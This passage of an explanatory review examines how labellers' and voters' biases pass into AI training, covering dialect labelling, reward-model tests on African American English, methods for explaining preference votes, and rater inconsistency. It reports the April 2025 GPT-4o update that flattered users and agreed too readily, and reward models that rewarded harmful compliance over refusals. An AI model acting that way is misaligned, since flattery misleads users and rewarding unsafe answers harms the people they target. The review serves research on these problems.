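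Kern and colleagues trained models on labels collected in different ways, which the dialect experiment had not done. They randomly assigned 917 people to five screen layouts and collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets in every layout. The share of offensive labels ranged from 51.6%, when both questions appeared on one screen, to 59.0%, when people labelled all their tweets for offensive language before starting on hate speech. The researchers then trained separate models on the labels from each layout and compared their predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For offensive language, agreement was 0.86 to 0.90 among models from the four layouts that separated the questions, but only 0.68 to 0.75 between those models and the ones from the single-screen layout.

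A change of about seven points in the labels was therefore enough to alter a model's predictions. The notes about dialect and race changed the labels on AAE tweets by 9 to 12 points, so a classifier trained entirely on labels collected with the notes would probably also behave differently, though nobody has shown that it would raise fewer false alarms. The layout results also show that a new design can change the share of offensive labels even if it tells the labellers nothing new, so an experiment on labelling needs a comparison group that sees almost the same screen.

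### Error or viewpoint

Much of this evidence has two possible interpretations. One is that each tweet has a correct label, so labellers who disagree with it are mistaken and their disagreement is noise to remove. The other, which Beck describes as "perspectivist", is that people differ in what offends them, so a dataset should record their disagreement as information for the model to learn.

The effects of layout and order at least partly support the first view. Someone who calls a tweet hateful after reading a mild one, and calls the same tweet harmless after reading a vicious one, does not hold two opinions about it. The dialect experiment also supports this view, since the workers who saw the notes probably had much the same values as those who did not, but differed in what they knew about the words.

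The nature of the task supports the second view. Offence is a reaction, so it is hard to say that someone who sincerely reports it is wrong. The workers in the dialect experiment seemed to understand this. When shown no note, they said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone but that only 26.9% offended them personally. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues argue that a majority vote is an inadequate way to combine such ratings, and suggest that models should predict how ratings vary with the rater.

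A majority vote can hide the views of AAE speakers. Suppose that a tenth of labellers speak AAE and all of them find a post harmless, while 60% of the other labellers find it offensive. Overall, 54% call it offensive, so a vote among a large number of labellers marks it as offensive and leaves no record of the AAE speakers' unanimous view. Recording the 54% figure would show that labellers disagreed. But the developer would also have to record how each group voted, because a post that divides every group almost evenly could produce the same figure.

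However, if every sincere rating is legitimate, as the viewpoint approach implies, then so are the ratings of people with racist beliefs who see nothing racist in anti-Black posts. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues do not accept this. They call toxicity subjective, but they also describe ratings of AAE as an "over-estimation" and ask for an "accurate estimation" of anti-Black language, which makes sense only if some ratings are better than others. They urge developers to consider everyone a system affects and to shift power towards the targets of abuse. That recommendation rests on a judgement about whose view should count, which cannot be derived from data on disagreement.

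Much of the dispute depends on what the label is for. If a company wants to predict how many readers will dislike a post, a label that records a reader's dislike is correct even if the reader misread the post. If the company wants to remove posts that attack people, the same label is an error, because the author attacked nobody. Developers often leave the purpose vague and then use labels that record readers' reactions to decide which posts to remove as attacks.

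Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest that developers include labellers who speak AAE or who understand that its typical words are not inherently toxic. Recruiting by race alone may not achieve this, because Black and White participants differed little in their ratings of the dialect. Developers also need to decide how to interpret the effect of the labelling task's layout. According to Kern and colleagues, changing the layout adds noise if there is one true label, but if the labels from every layout are equally valid, choosing a layout changes the concept that the model learns.

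### The dialect in reward models

Chatbot training uses another kind of labeller, people who choose between answers. Eckman, Kern and colleagues, in *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in March 2023 that the bias that made him most nervous was that of these human raters. Two studies have since tested how reward models, which learn from such choices how to score answers, treat AAE.

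Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 popular reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for such models. Each prompt came with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers rewrote the prompts and answers in AAE with software that applies rules of grammar and pronunciation, then checked whether each model still gave the preferred answer the higher score. All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but favoured an answer that gave out a number when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

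All 17 models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than the same answers in AAE, even when the prompt was in AAE. A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English. Whether that harms them depends partly on what they want. Mire and colleagues cite research in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

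The result did not hold up when people had written both versions. On 2,365 such pairs, mostly tweets, six models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred AAE and two showed no clear preference. However, these texts came without prompts and look little like the chatbot answers that reward models normally score. The rewritten answers, in turn, may sound unnatural. In one rewriting tool's own evaluation, student speakers of AAE rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Some of the reward models' lower scores for rewritten answers may therefore be a response to odd phrasing.

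Mire and colleagues suggest that the fall in accuracy may come partly from a shortage of AAE in preference data. If so, that part of the fall comes from an unrepresentative sample, not from raters voting against the dialect. A model trained on their votes has few examples from which to learn how to rank answers in AAE.

In *The Dialect Tax* (August 2026), Yang looked for the source of the problem at every stage of building a language model. One experiment gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and in AAE, each followed by the same correct answer. A model that responded only to meaning would give both versions the same score. Eight of the ten showed a significant average difference, but which version scored higher depended on the task.

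| Task | Average score in standard English minus score in AAE |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

Standard English scored higher on algorithm problems, while AAE scored higher on logic and planning. The differences were small compared with the ordinary spread of scores. When Yang offered the models single words or fragments as answers, those found only in the AAE texts scored higher on average than those found only in the standard English texts. A simple bias against AAE would not predict this result or the split between tasks.

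Which dialect was favoured also depended on how far the underlying language model had been trained. Reward models are built from either a "base" model, which has only learned to predict text, or a model further trained to follow instructions. Among reward models from AI2, a research institute, the average difference favoured standard English by 0.41 when the starting model was the base version of Llama 8B, and AAE by 0.19 when it was the instruction-trained version.

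Rater prejudice alone can't easily explain these reversals. Raters who simply disliked AAE would vote against it on any subject, and a model trained on their votes should score it lower in both logic and algorithms. If the two AI2 models were trained on the same votes, their opposite preferences must come from something else.

Yang also found a gap in models that had not yet learned from any rater. AAE was harder for all nine base models to predict than standard English with the same meaning. On average, they gave each piece of an AAE text a probability about 1.75 times lower. A possible cause was the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces before a model reads it, because it often splits dialect spellings into more fragments. But when Yang made instruction-trained models read every text letter by letter, the gap in accuracy between the dialects narrowed in four and widened in five.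 Any disadvantage for the dialect must therefore come at least partly from what the models learned from ordinary text, and a reward model built on one of them can start with that disadvantage.

Raters' votes could still add to the bias already present, and a prejudice that affects only some subjects could produce some of the reversals. Yang trained no models, so the study finds differences at several stages but doesn't show how much each contributes to the final behaviour. A clean test would train several reward models from the same base model on votes about the same answers, with only some raters told about the dialect. This would extend the 2019 experiment to chatbots and add the retraining it lacked.

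## Votes on chatbot answers

The researchers who studied African American English knew what they were looking for and built their tests around the dialect. A developer with a hundred thousand votes on chatbot answers may not know which biases to test for. A reward model trained on the votes would predict them, but its scores wouldn't show why people preferred one answer to another. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which researchers from UC Berkeley and Meta presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a way to search votes for patterns that nobody specified in advance.

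Such patterns may reflect a taste for style, such as a liking for bullet points or flattery, or a social prejudice. A taste for style affects the answers that everyone receives, while a social prejudice affects how answers portray or serve a particular group. A reward model learns both in the same way, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other, and most research on votes concerns style.

### From pairs of answers to readable features

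The researchers applied their three-step method to seven public datasets. They left out questions with one correct answer, such as mathematics problems, because voters would probably judge those answers on correctness.

The first step finds common differences between paired answers without using the votes. A program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts answer B's list from answer A's. The resulting list captures how the two answers differ, but its individual numbers have no readable meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to compress each of these lists into 32 features and rebuild the list from them. It is limited to an average of four features per pair, which pushes each feature towards a single recurring difference, such as the use of emojis. A positive value means that A shows more of the feature,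 and a negative value means that B does.

In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the answers. To check the description, another language model judges which answer it fits better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers keep a description only if these judgements correlate with the feature's values more than chance would explain. About 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, only about five passed.

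The third step brings in the votes. For each feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of winning a vote changes with the feature:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(a + b × feature + c × difference in word count)

The sigmoid also links scores to votes in a reward model. The word count is included because voters often favour longer answers, and without it a feature such as "gives many details" might only measure length.

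The coefficient b is hard to interpret directly, so the researchers convert it into a change in win rate. They simplify the feature to 1 if A shows more of it and 0 if B does. For two answers of equal length, with a = 0.64 and b = −1.28, A wins sigmoid(0.64) = 65.5% of the time if B has the feature and sigmoid(0.64 − 1.28) = 34.5% of the time if A has it. The change is −31 percentage points, which is the reported result for refusals on LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. This is the gap between the two win rates, not a drop from 50%, so an answer that refuses beats one that does not about 35% of the time.

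### What voters favoured

| Dataset | What one answer does more than the other | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or description | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 | 23% |
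| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

LMArena voters' strongest preference was against refusals. The researchers read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that most of the refusals were correct because the request was toxic. Voters almost always chose the other answer, even when it was harmful.

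Raters in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, had the opposite preference. The datasets also differ on jokes, which win votes on Reddit and LMArena but lose them in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine several datasets to train one reward model, so contradictory votes may cancel out or affect the model in unintended ways. The contradictions could arise because voters have different tasks, even if they hold the same values. An LMArena visitor who has just asked for a sexual story votes on whether a refusal was a good answer, while someone else may be hired to judge harmlessness.

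Raters within a single dataset also have different preferences. In Community Alignment, whose raters have identification numbers, the most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Paragraphs lost votes overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% of raters preferred them. Training a chatbot with a reward model that learns one score for everybody would give that minority more lists.

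### How much of the voting the features explain

The researchers used a measure called AUC to test how well the features predicted votes. AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher predicted win rate to a randomly chosen pair that A won than to one that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The readable features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same votes reached 0.766, so the features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

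The datasets behind this average differ widely. On LMArena the features almost matched the reward model, scoring 0.700 against its 0.716. On HH-RLHF they scored only 0.587 against its 0.789, less than a third of the improvement. A developer who read the list of features for HH-RLHF and found nothing objectionable would therefore know little about most of what a reward model learns from those votes.

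A second test compared the features with notes in which some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices. The method had never used these notes. A language model judged whether each of 5,000 notes mentioned any of the four features most active in the corresponding pair of answers. It found a match for 60.4% of the notes, compared with 33.3% when the four features were chosen at random from the inactive ones.

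The features therefore often pick out something the rater had in mind. But the judge counted a match whenever the note and the feature were about the same subject, even if they pointed in opposite directions. People are also poor at explaining their own choices, and few would write down a prejudice. This test can confirm reasons raters are willing to give, but would probably miss the ones they hide or do not notice.

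### Reversing a thousand votes

The researchers then used their finding about refusals to repair a reward model. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, so that the data favoured the refusal. They trained one reward model on the original votes and others on the altered ones, and tested them with RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench.

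The model trained on the original votes had learned to prefer unsafe answers. It was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. After the researchers reversed 1,000 votes, accuracy on these questions rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other questions, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

This is direct evidence that an explanation of training data can lead to a better model. The well-chosen corrections had a large effect even though they were few compared with the roughly 240,000 votes in the two LMArena collections before filtering. Unlike the new decisions in the apprenticeship example, these corrections replaced the harmful labels rather than adding to them.

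The researchers decided that the pattern was wrong and overruled the voters. Few people would object to this when the request is toxic, but a developer could use the same technique to reverse any preference it disliked. The experiment also stopped at the reward model, so it does not show how much safer a chatbot trained with the new scores would be.

### Missing differences and unknown motives

Votes can reveal a preference only if the paired answers differ on it. If every answer about a nurse calls the nurse "she", votes between those answers cannot show whether voters would mind a male nurse. *What's In My Human Feedback?* therefore separates measurable preferences (the ways the answers differ) from expressed preferences (the differences that predict votes).

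The preferences that votes reveal depend partly on the answers raters can choose from. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment used one model and told it to write four answers with diverse values. These differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned social justice. A preference about social justice could easily show up in Community Alignment and be missed in PRISM.

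Shapira and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, only votes between an answer that has a trait and one that lacks it can make a reward model's average scores for the two kinds of answer differ. But a real reward model must still score an answer about a male nurse even if none appeared in the votes, and it may carry over a bias from ordinary text, as the tests on AAE suggested. A reward model can therefore be prejudiced even when its dataset of votes shows no sign of prejudice.

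The method can also miss a prejudice that depends on who is asking, because it examines the answers without the questions. Suppose raters prefer simple answers to questions from women and technical answers to questions from men. The autoencoder might find a feature for simplicity, but the two preferences would cancel out, so the feature would seem not to matter. The researchers report that adding the questions barely improved their predictions on average, but this doesn't rule out a prejudice that affected few votes.

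A pattern in the votes also does not reveal the voters' motive. In Community Alignment, sustainability had a strong negative result (−34 points), but raters seem to have rejected advice they had not asked for, rather than environmentalism itself. One person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another asked for help building a first website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Hostility to environmentalism is also a less likely explanation because 75% of the dataset's raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

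Political views may still have played some part, because the strength of this preference varied significantly with raters' politics and country. The regression shows only that answers mentioning sustainability lost more often, not why. A reward model trained on these votes wouldn't have the raters' reasons either, so it could learn to mark down sustainability even when someone asks how to reduce their emissions, a bias that few of the raters held.

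### Asking a language model for the voters' rules

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method, which starts by asking a language model to guess why people voted as they did. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. The inverse method looks for a constitution that fits votes people have already cast.

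A language model reads pairs of answers and the votes on them, and proposes principles such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model checks each remaining principle against the votes, and the program keeps the principles that agree with the votes most often and contradict them least. The researchers test the final list by giving it to a language model and asking the model to reproduce votes that were not used to write the list.

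In one experiment, the researchers reversed every majority vote in a small dataset, so that the "voters" now preferred worse answers. The language model GPT-4o matched 27% of unseen reversed votes on its own and 66% when given a constitution drawn from reversed votes, so the constitution had evidently captured something about these unusual preferences. On the original votes, a constitution brought no improvement, because GPT-4o already matched most of them when asked simply to choose the better answer. High agreement on ordinary votes is therefore weak evidence that a constitution's principles explain them, since the model may make the same choices without using those principles.

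*What's In My Human Feedback?* compares the two methods on five datasets, using the ten strongest features or principles that each method found in each dataset. Of its own 50, 43 were statistically significant predictors of votes, compared with 28 for *Inverse Constitutional AI*. *Inverse Constitutional AI* also missed the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers. The newer method's designers ran this comparison, and the older method did better on one dataset when they tested the features and principles together. Findeis and colleagues say their constitutions are "lossy" and not unique, so a different list could fit the same votes equally well.

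The methods could also miss a prejudice in different ways. The autoencoder finds differences between answers before anyone looks at the votes, while a language model asked to explain a vote may suggest a socially acceptable reason and overlook a prejudiced one. Both methods rely on a language model to describe the patterns they find. *RewardExplainer* (2026) extends this work from votes to reward models. It looks for recurring reasons behind a model's scores, then rewrites rejected answers to match the biases it has found and uses the rewritten answers as new training data.

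### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

A reward model can exaggerate voters' preferences, so knowing those preferences would still not be enough to predict exactly what the model does. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for five traits: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They first sampled 2,500 pairs of answers from a popular training dataset. When only one answer in a pair used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

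The researchers then created pairs that differed mainly in one trait. A language model rewrote an answer to add the trait, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models trained on the popular dataset scored them. The reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of the pairs. On average across the five traits, the presence of a trait correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's.

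Part of this gap follows from how scores work. If voters choose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, the score difference that fits their votes is only about 0.18, but it always favours the answer with jargon. A developer who always keeps the higher-scoring answer will therefore choose the one with jargon every time the two answers differ in nothing else.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the people in the test mildly disliked the traits on average, while the reward models gave higher scores to answers that had them. Some of the difference may arise because the models were trained on other people's votes. The people in the test may also have noticed jargon more easily when the answers differed in no other way.

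The exaggeration also varied by trait. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. For lists, the choices mostly matched, because people favored lists about as much as the models did. The reward models favored flattery no more than people did, but general-purpose language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

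Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding training pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted trait. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on jargon and vagueness, and scores on a general test barely changed. For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did and the new examples widened that gap. The method helped most where the models had in fact favored a trait more than people did, so researchers need to measure human preferences before using it.

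### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

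OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive response from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The trial had the same weakness as testing a model on labels from the people who labeled its training data, because users who reward flattery when they vote on answers will probably also reward it when they try out a new model. The expert testers used a different standard, so their doubts provided information that the trial did not.

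The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time and that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

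The case shows that a taste shared among users can plausibly affect a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, published no figures, and changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that users' own ratings might be especially prone to this problem. A person who asks a question based on a mistake is likely to believe it, and so may prefer an answer that confirms it. An independent rater is less likely to hold the same false belief. The researchers predict, but have not tested, that models trained on ratings from the people who wrote the questions will be more sycophantic than models trained on other people's ratings. If this is right, the bias could be hard to spot in a summary of the votes,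 because users on both sides of a political dispute would reward answers that agree with them, and the votes as a whole might favour neither side.

### Votes without a stable preference

Everything so far assumes that a vote expresses a preference, which may not always be true. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. One PRISM rater saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and the chatbot's offer to help, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

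The researchers looked for cases where the same person had rated two very similar exchanges. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 pairs differed by that much. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

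They then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They judged that in 25 of these the person had no real preference, as with the greeting, and that in another 14 the person seemed to have built a preference on the spot. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases. The data are also scores on a scale, and people may be more consistent when choosing between two answers.

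If such responses were random, they would weaken any bias in the votes. Suppose four-fifths of voters choose a flattering answer 60% of the time and the rest choose at random. The overall share falls to 58%, and the score difference shrinks from 0.41 to 0.32. But in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Some of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be arithmetical, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

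The inconsistency remained among raters who passed attention checks, and it varied with the wording and type of content, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence against inattention as the explanation. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of it, so a developer could not remove it by excluding a particular group. Whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model is still an open question.

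Explanations are also less useful when votes are unstable. A summary may show that a person tends to choose a certain kind of answer, but if the wording or order of the questions produced those choices, the person has no underlying attitude to recognise and correct.

### Evidence of social prejudice

Little of this evidence concerns social prejudice. None of the 20 features that *What's In My Human Feedback?* highlights is about how an answer portrays or treats a social group. The five traits that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied involve style or flattery, as does the fault in GPT-4o. Evidence about social groups comes mainly from tests of finished reward models, including the mixed results on AAE, and from one study of images and video.

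In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested reward models with short texts that could continue in a stereotypical or an anti-stereotypical way. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured stereotypes about gender and 12 favoured stereotypes about occupations. None significantly favoured anti-stereotypical continuations in either category. On race, seven favoured stereotypical continuations and seven favoured anti-stereotypical ones.

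A single overall score can hide such preferences. For one leading model, Skywork-8B, the published results convert to these percentages:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Share in which the stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Occupation | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The model appears neutral overall only because its preference for gender and occupational stereotypes cancels out its avoidance of racial and, less certainly, religious ones. The religion result is based on too few pairs to rule out chance.

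It is unclear whether these preferences came from voters. In a second test, Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed only the pronouns in sentences about people at work. Skywork-8B scored the male versions higher, two other leading models scored the female versions higher, and two showed no clear preference, although the models were trained on partly overlapping votes. The researchers conclude that this preference depends largely on the individual training run. They also found that a reward model's underlying language model was a better predictor of how well the reward model avoided racial and religious stereotypes than its rank on a standard test. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) also found social biases that varied between reward models. Neither result rules out prejudiced votes, but a prejudice that all voters shared should have pushed the models in the same direction.

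*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how social bias passes from votes into a model's output. In two datasets of people's choices between computer-generated images, the researchers found uneven preferences about gender and a strong preference for images of White people. Reward models trained on these datasets had the same biases, but stronger. The researchers then used such reward models to tune a video generator and compared its videos before and after. Reward models that favoured men or women shifted the gender of the people in the videos in the same direction. Tuning also made a person's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from one frame to the next, so biased portrayals became more stable.

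Unlike the studies of chatbot text, this study traces the bias through every stage. But its evidence about the voters' motives is no better than the evidence in the sustainability example. People may have preferred images of White people because of prejudice, or because the image generators drew White faces more convincingly. To separate these explanations, researchers would need votes on equally convincing images that differed only in the race of the person shown.

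## People who know their choices will train a model

People often train a model without thinking about it, for example by lingering on a post or skipping a song. If a company told them this and they then chose more carefully, that might remove some bias before any model learned it, without anyone having to find or explain it first. No experiment described here tests this idea directly. One team told people that their choices would train an AI, but studied fairness over money. Another studied favouritism towards people's own social group, but varied how hurried people were rather than what they knew about training.

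### Rejecting money to teach an AI

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies that used the ultimatum game, a standard test of attitudes to fairness. In the game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both players receive their shares; otherwise, neither receives anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total.

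Participants played as responders and received offers from other people or from an AI. The researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI proposer, and told the others nothing about training. The five studies each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU news release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Across the studies, people who believed they were training an AI changed their choices to teach it to make fair offers.

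*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments of this kind. Each participant responded to 24 offers to split $10, half from an AI and half from a person. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. People in the training groups saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. In the first experiment, these participants expected to face the AI in a later session. The second experiment added a group who knew that only other participants would face it.

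The paper shows acceptance rates only in charts, but its test statistics imply the following differences between each training group and people who heard nothing about training. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much participants typically differ from one another.

| Experiment | Who would face the AI | People in the training group | Extra rejection of unfair offers (standard deviations) |
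|---|---|---|---|
| First | The participant | 110 | 0.36 |
| Second | The participant | 127 | 0.62 |
| Second | Only other people | 107 | 0.69 |

All three differences were statistically significant. In the first experiment, participants may have rejected more offers to earn more later, because an AI that learns that low offers fail should make them better ones. The third row makes this explanation less likely, since people who would never meet the AI rejected unfair offers about as often as those who would. They may still have hoped that other people would do the same when training an AI for them.

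Rejecting unfair offers also cost participants little. The researchers paid each participant 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. If every amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all the unfair offers lost about 5 cents on average. It is unknown whether people would give up larger sums to teach an AI.

GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the effect remained when the researchers removed the webcam icon, which might have changed behaviour by making people feel watched. It is less clear what participants thought they were doing. In the 2023 experiments, nobody told them how the AI would learn, so their choices depended on their own guesses. Kool told WashU that the team had not asked people about their motives, and that the task may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

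### Habit, intuition and unread notices

The change in behaviour lasted beyond the training. When participants returned two or three days later to play again, the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. The first session took only about five minutes, though, so participants may instead have remembered the rule they had used and stuck to it. Under either explanation, a developer who removes a training notice can't assume that people will immediately return to their usual choices.

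In the next experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested whether people think harder when they train an AI. They reversed the AI's future role. Participants again responded to offers, but the AI they trained would later respond to proposals from them or from other participants. People who expected to make those proposals had a selfish reason to accept low offers, because they would earn a little now and teach the AI to accept their own low offers later. Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers infer that people rely more on intuition when they train an AI.

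The result is evidence that people weren't carefully calculating their personal gain, but it is weaker evidence that they acted on intuition. Someone who thought for a long time and decided that fairness mattered more than a few cents would also reject the offers.

Outside the laboratory, people may not take in a training notice. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) note that privacy rules increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training and obtain consent. In one experiment, they varied whether participants could opt into training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI. Most people opted in, but most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, participants spent a similar amount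 of time reading a detailed notice as a brief one, and their behaviour changed similarly.

The researchers conclude that a notice changes the training data only when people engage with it. But people chose whether to read it, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness. The 2023 experiments also kept a reminder on screen constantly, which is far more prominent than a typical consent form, so they probably overstate the effect of an ordinary notice.

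### Snap choices and favouritism

Prejudice raises a different problem, because people may act on it without meaning to. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) argues that snap decisions contain more of this bias than considered ones, so an algorithm trained on snap decisions should be more biased. The paper focuses on favouritism towards one's own group, such as people of the same race, over an "out-group".

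Their model begins with the value that a person would place on an item after some thought. The higher the value, the more likely the person is to choose the item. If it comes from someone in the out-group, however, the person acts as if it were worth less, and this discount is larger when the choice is automatic. Suppose an item's value is 1, which gives it a 73% chance of being chosen under the model's sigmoid formula. A 10% discount lowers the chance to 71%, and a 50% discount lowers it to 62%. (The formula works as intended only for items with a value above zero. For less attractive items, the same discount makes people more likely to choose them. Subtracting a fixed penalty would avoid this without changing the argument.)

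An algorithm that ranks items is trained on people's choices without access to the values behind them, and it can amplify the bias it learns. It ranks each new item based on past choices about similar ones, so bias against some out-group posts can lower the ranking of all of them. It also pools data from many users, which spreads the bias of some to the recommendations of others.

Averaging enlarges the bias further. Suppose people click on own-group posts 1 percentage point more often than on out-group posts. Click rates also vary from post to post, with a standard deviation of 1 point from factors in the algorithm's data and 5 points from factors outside it. If you pick a random post from each group, the own-group post has the higher actual click rate about 56% of the time. The algorithm's predictions average over the factors outside its data, so it ranks the own-group post higher about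 76% of the time.

Agan and colleagues tested their theory with film recommendations. Participants saw films from a pool of 42, three at a time, each with a real review and a line such as "Amanda A. recommends". They could load more films until they had chosen four, and they expected a link to watch one of their choices. The researchers used recommender names that signaled different races and genders and assigned them to films at random, so film quality could not explain a preference for one group's recommendations.

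In half the conditions, the researchers varied only the time pressure. Rushed participants had five minutes, read that this was not much time, and watched a clock count down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, read that this was plenty, and saw a clock that counted in minutes. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same group of people, whose choices neither algorithm had been trained on.

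| Experiment | Own-group advantage in people's choices: rushed | Own-group advantage in people's choices: unhurried | Own-group advantage in the algorithm's ranking: rushed | Own-group advantage in the algorithm's ranking: unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 981 people of mixed race and gender | 3.1 points | 1.4 points | 2.7 places | about 1 place |
| Second, 753 White men | 0.5 points (not significant) | 0.8 points (not significant) | 3.3 places | 1.9 places |

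The first experiment fits the theory. Participants chose out-group recommendations 17.8% of the time. But the evidence that haste made the difference is weaker than it looks. According to the paper, the recommender's name mattered only in the rushed condition, although unhurried participants also showed a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The margins of error suggest that the 1.7-point difference between the conditions could easily be chance.

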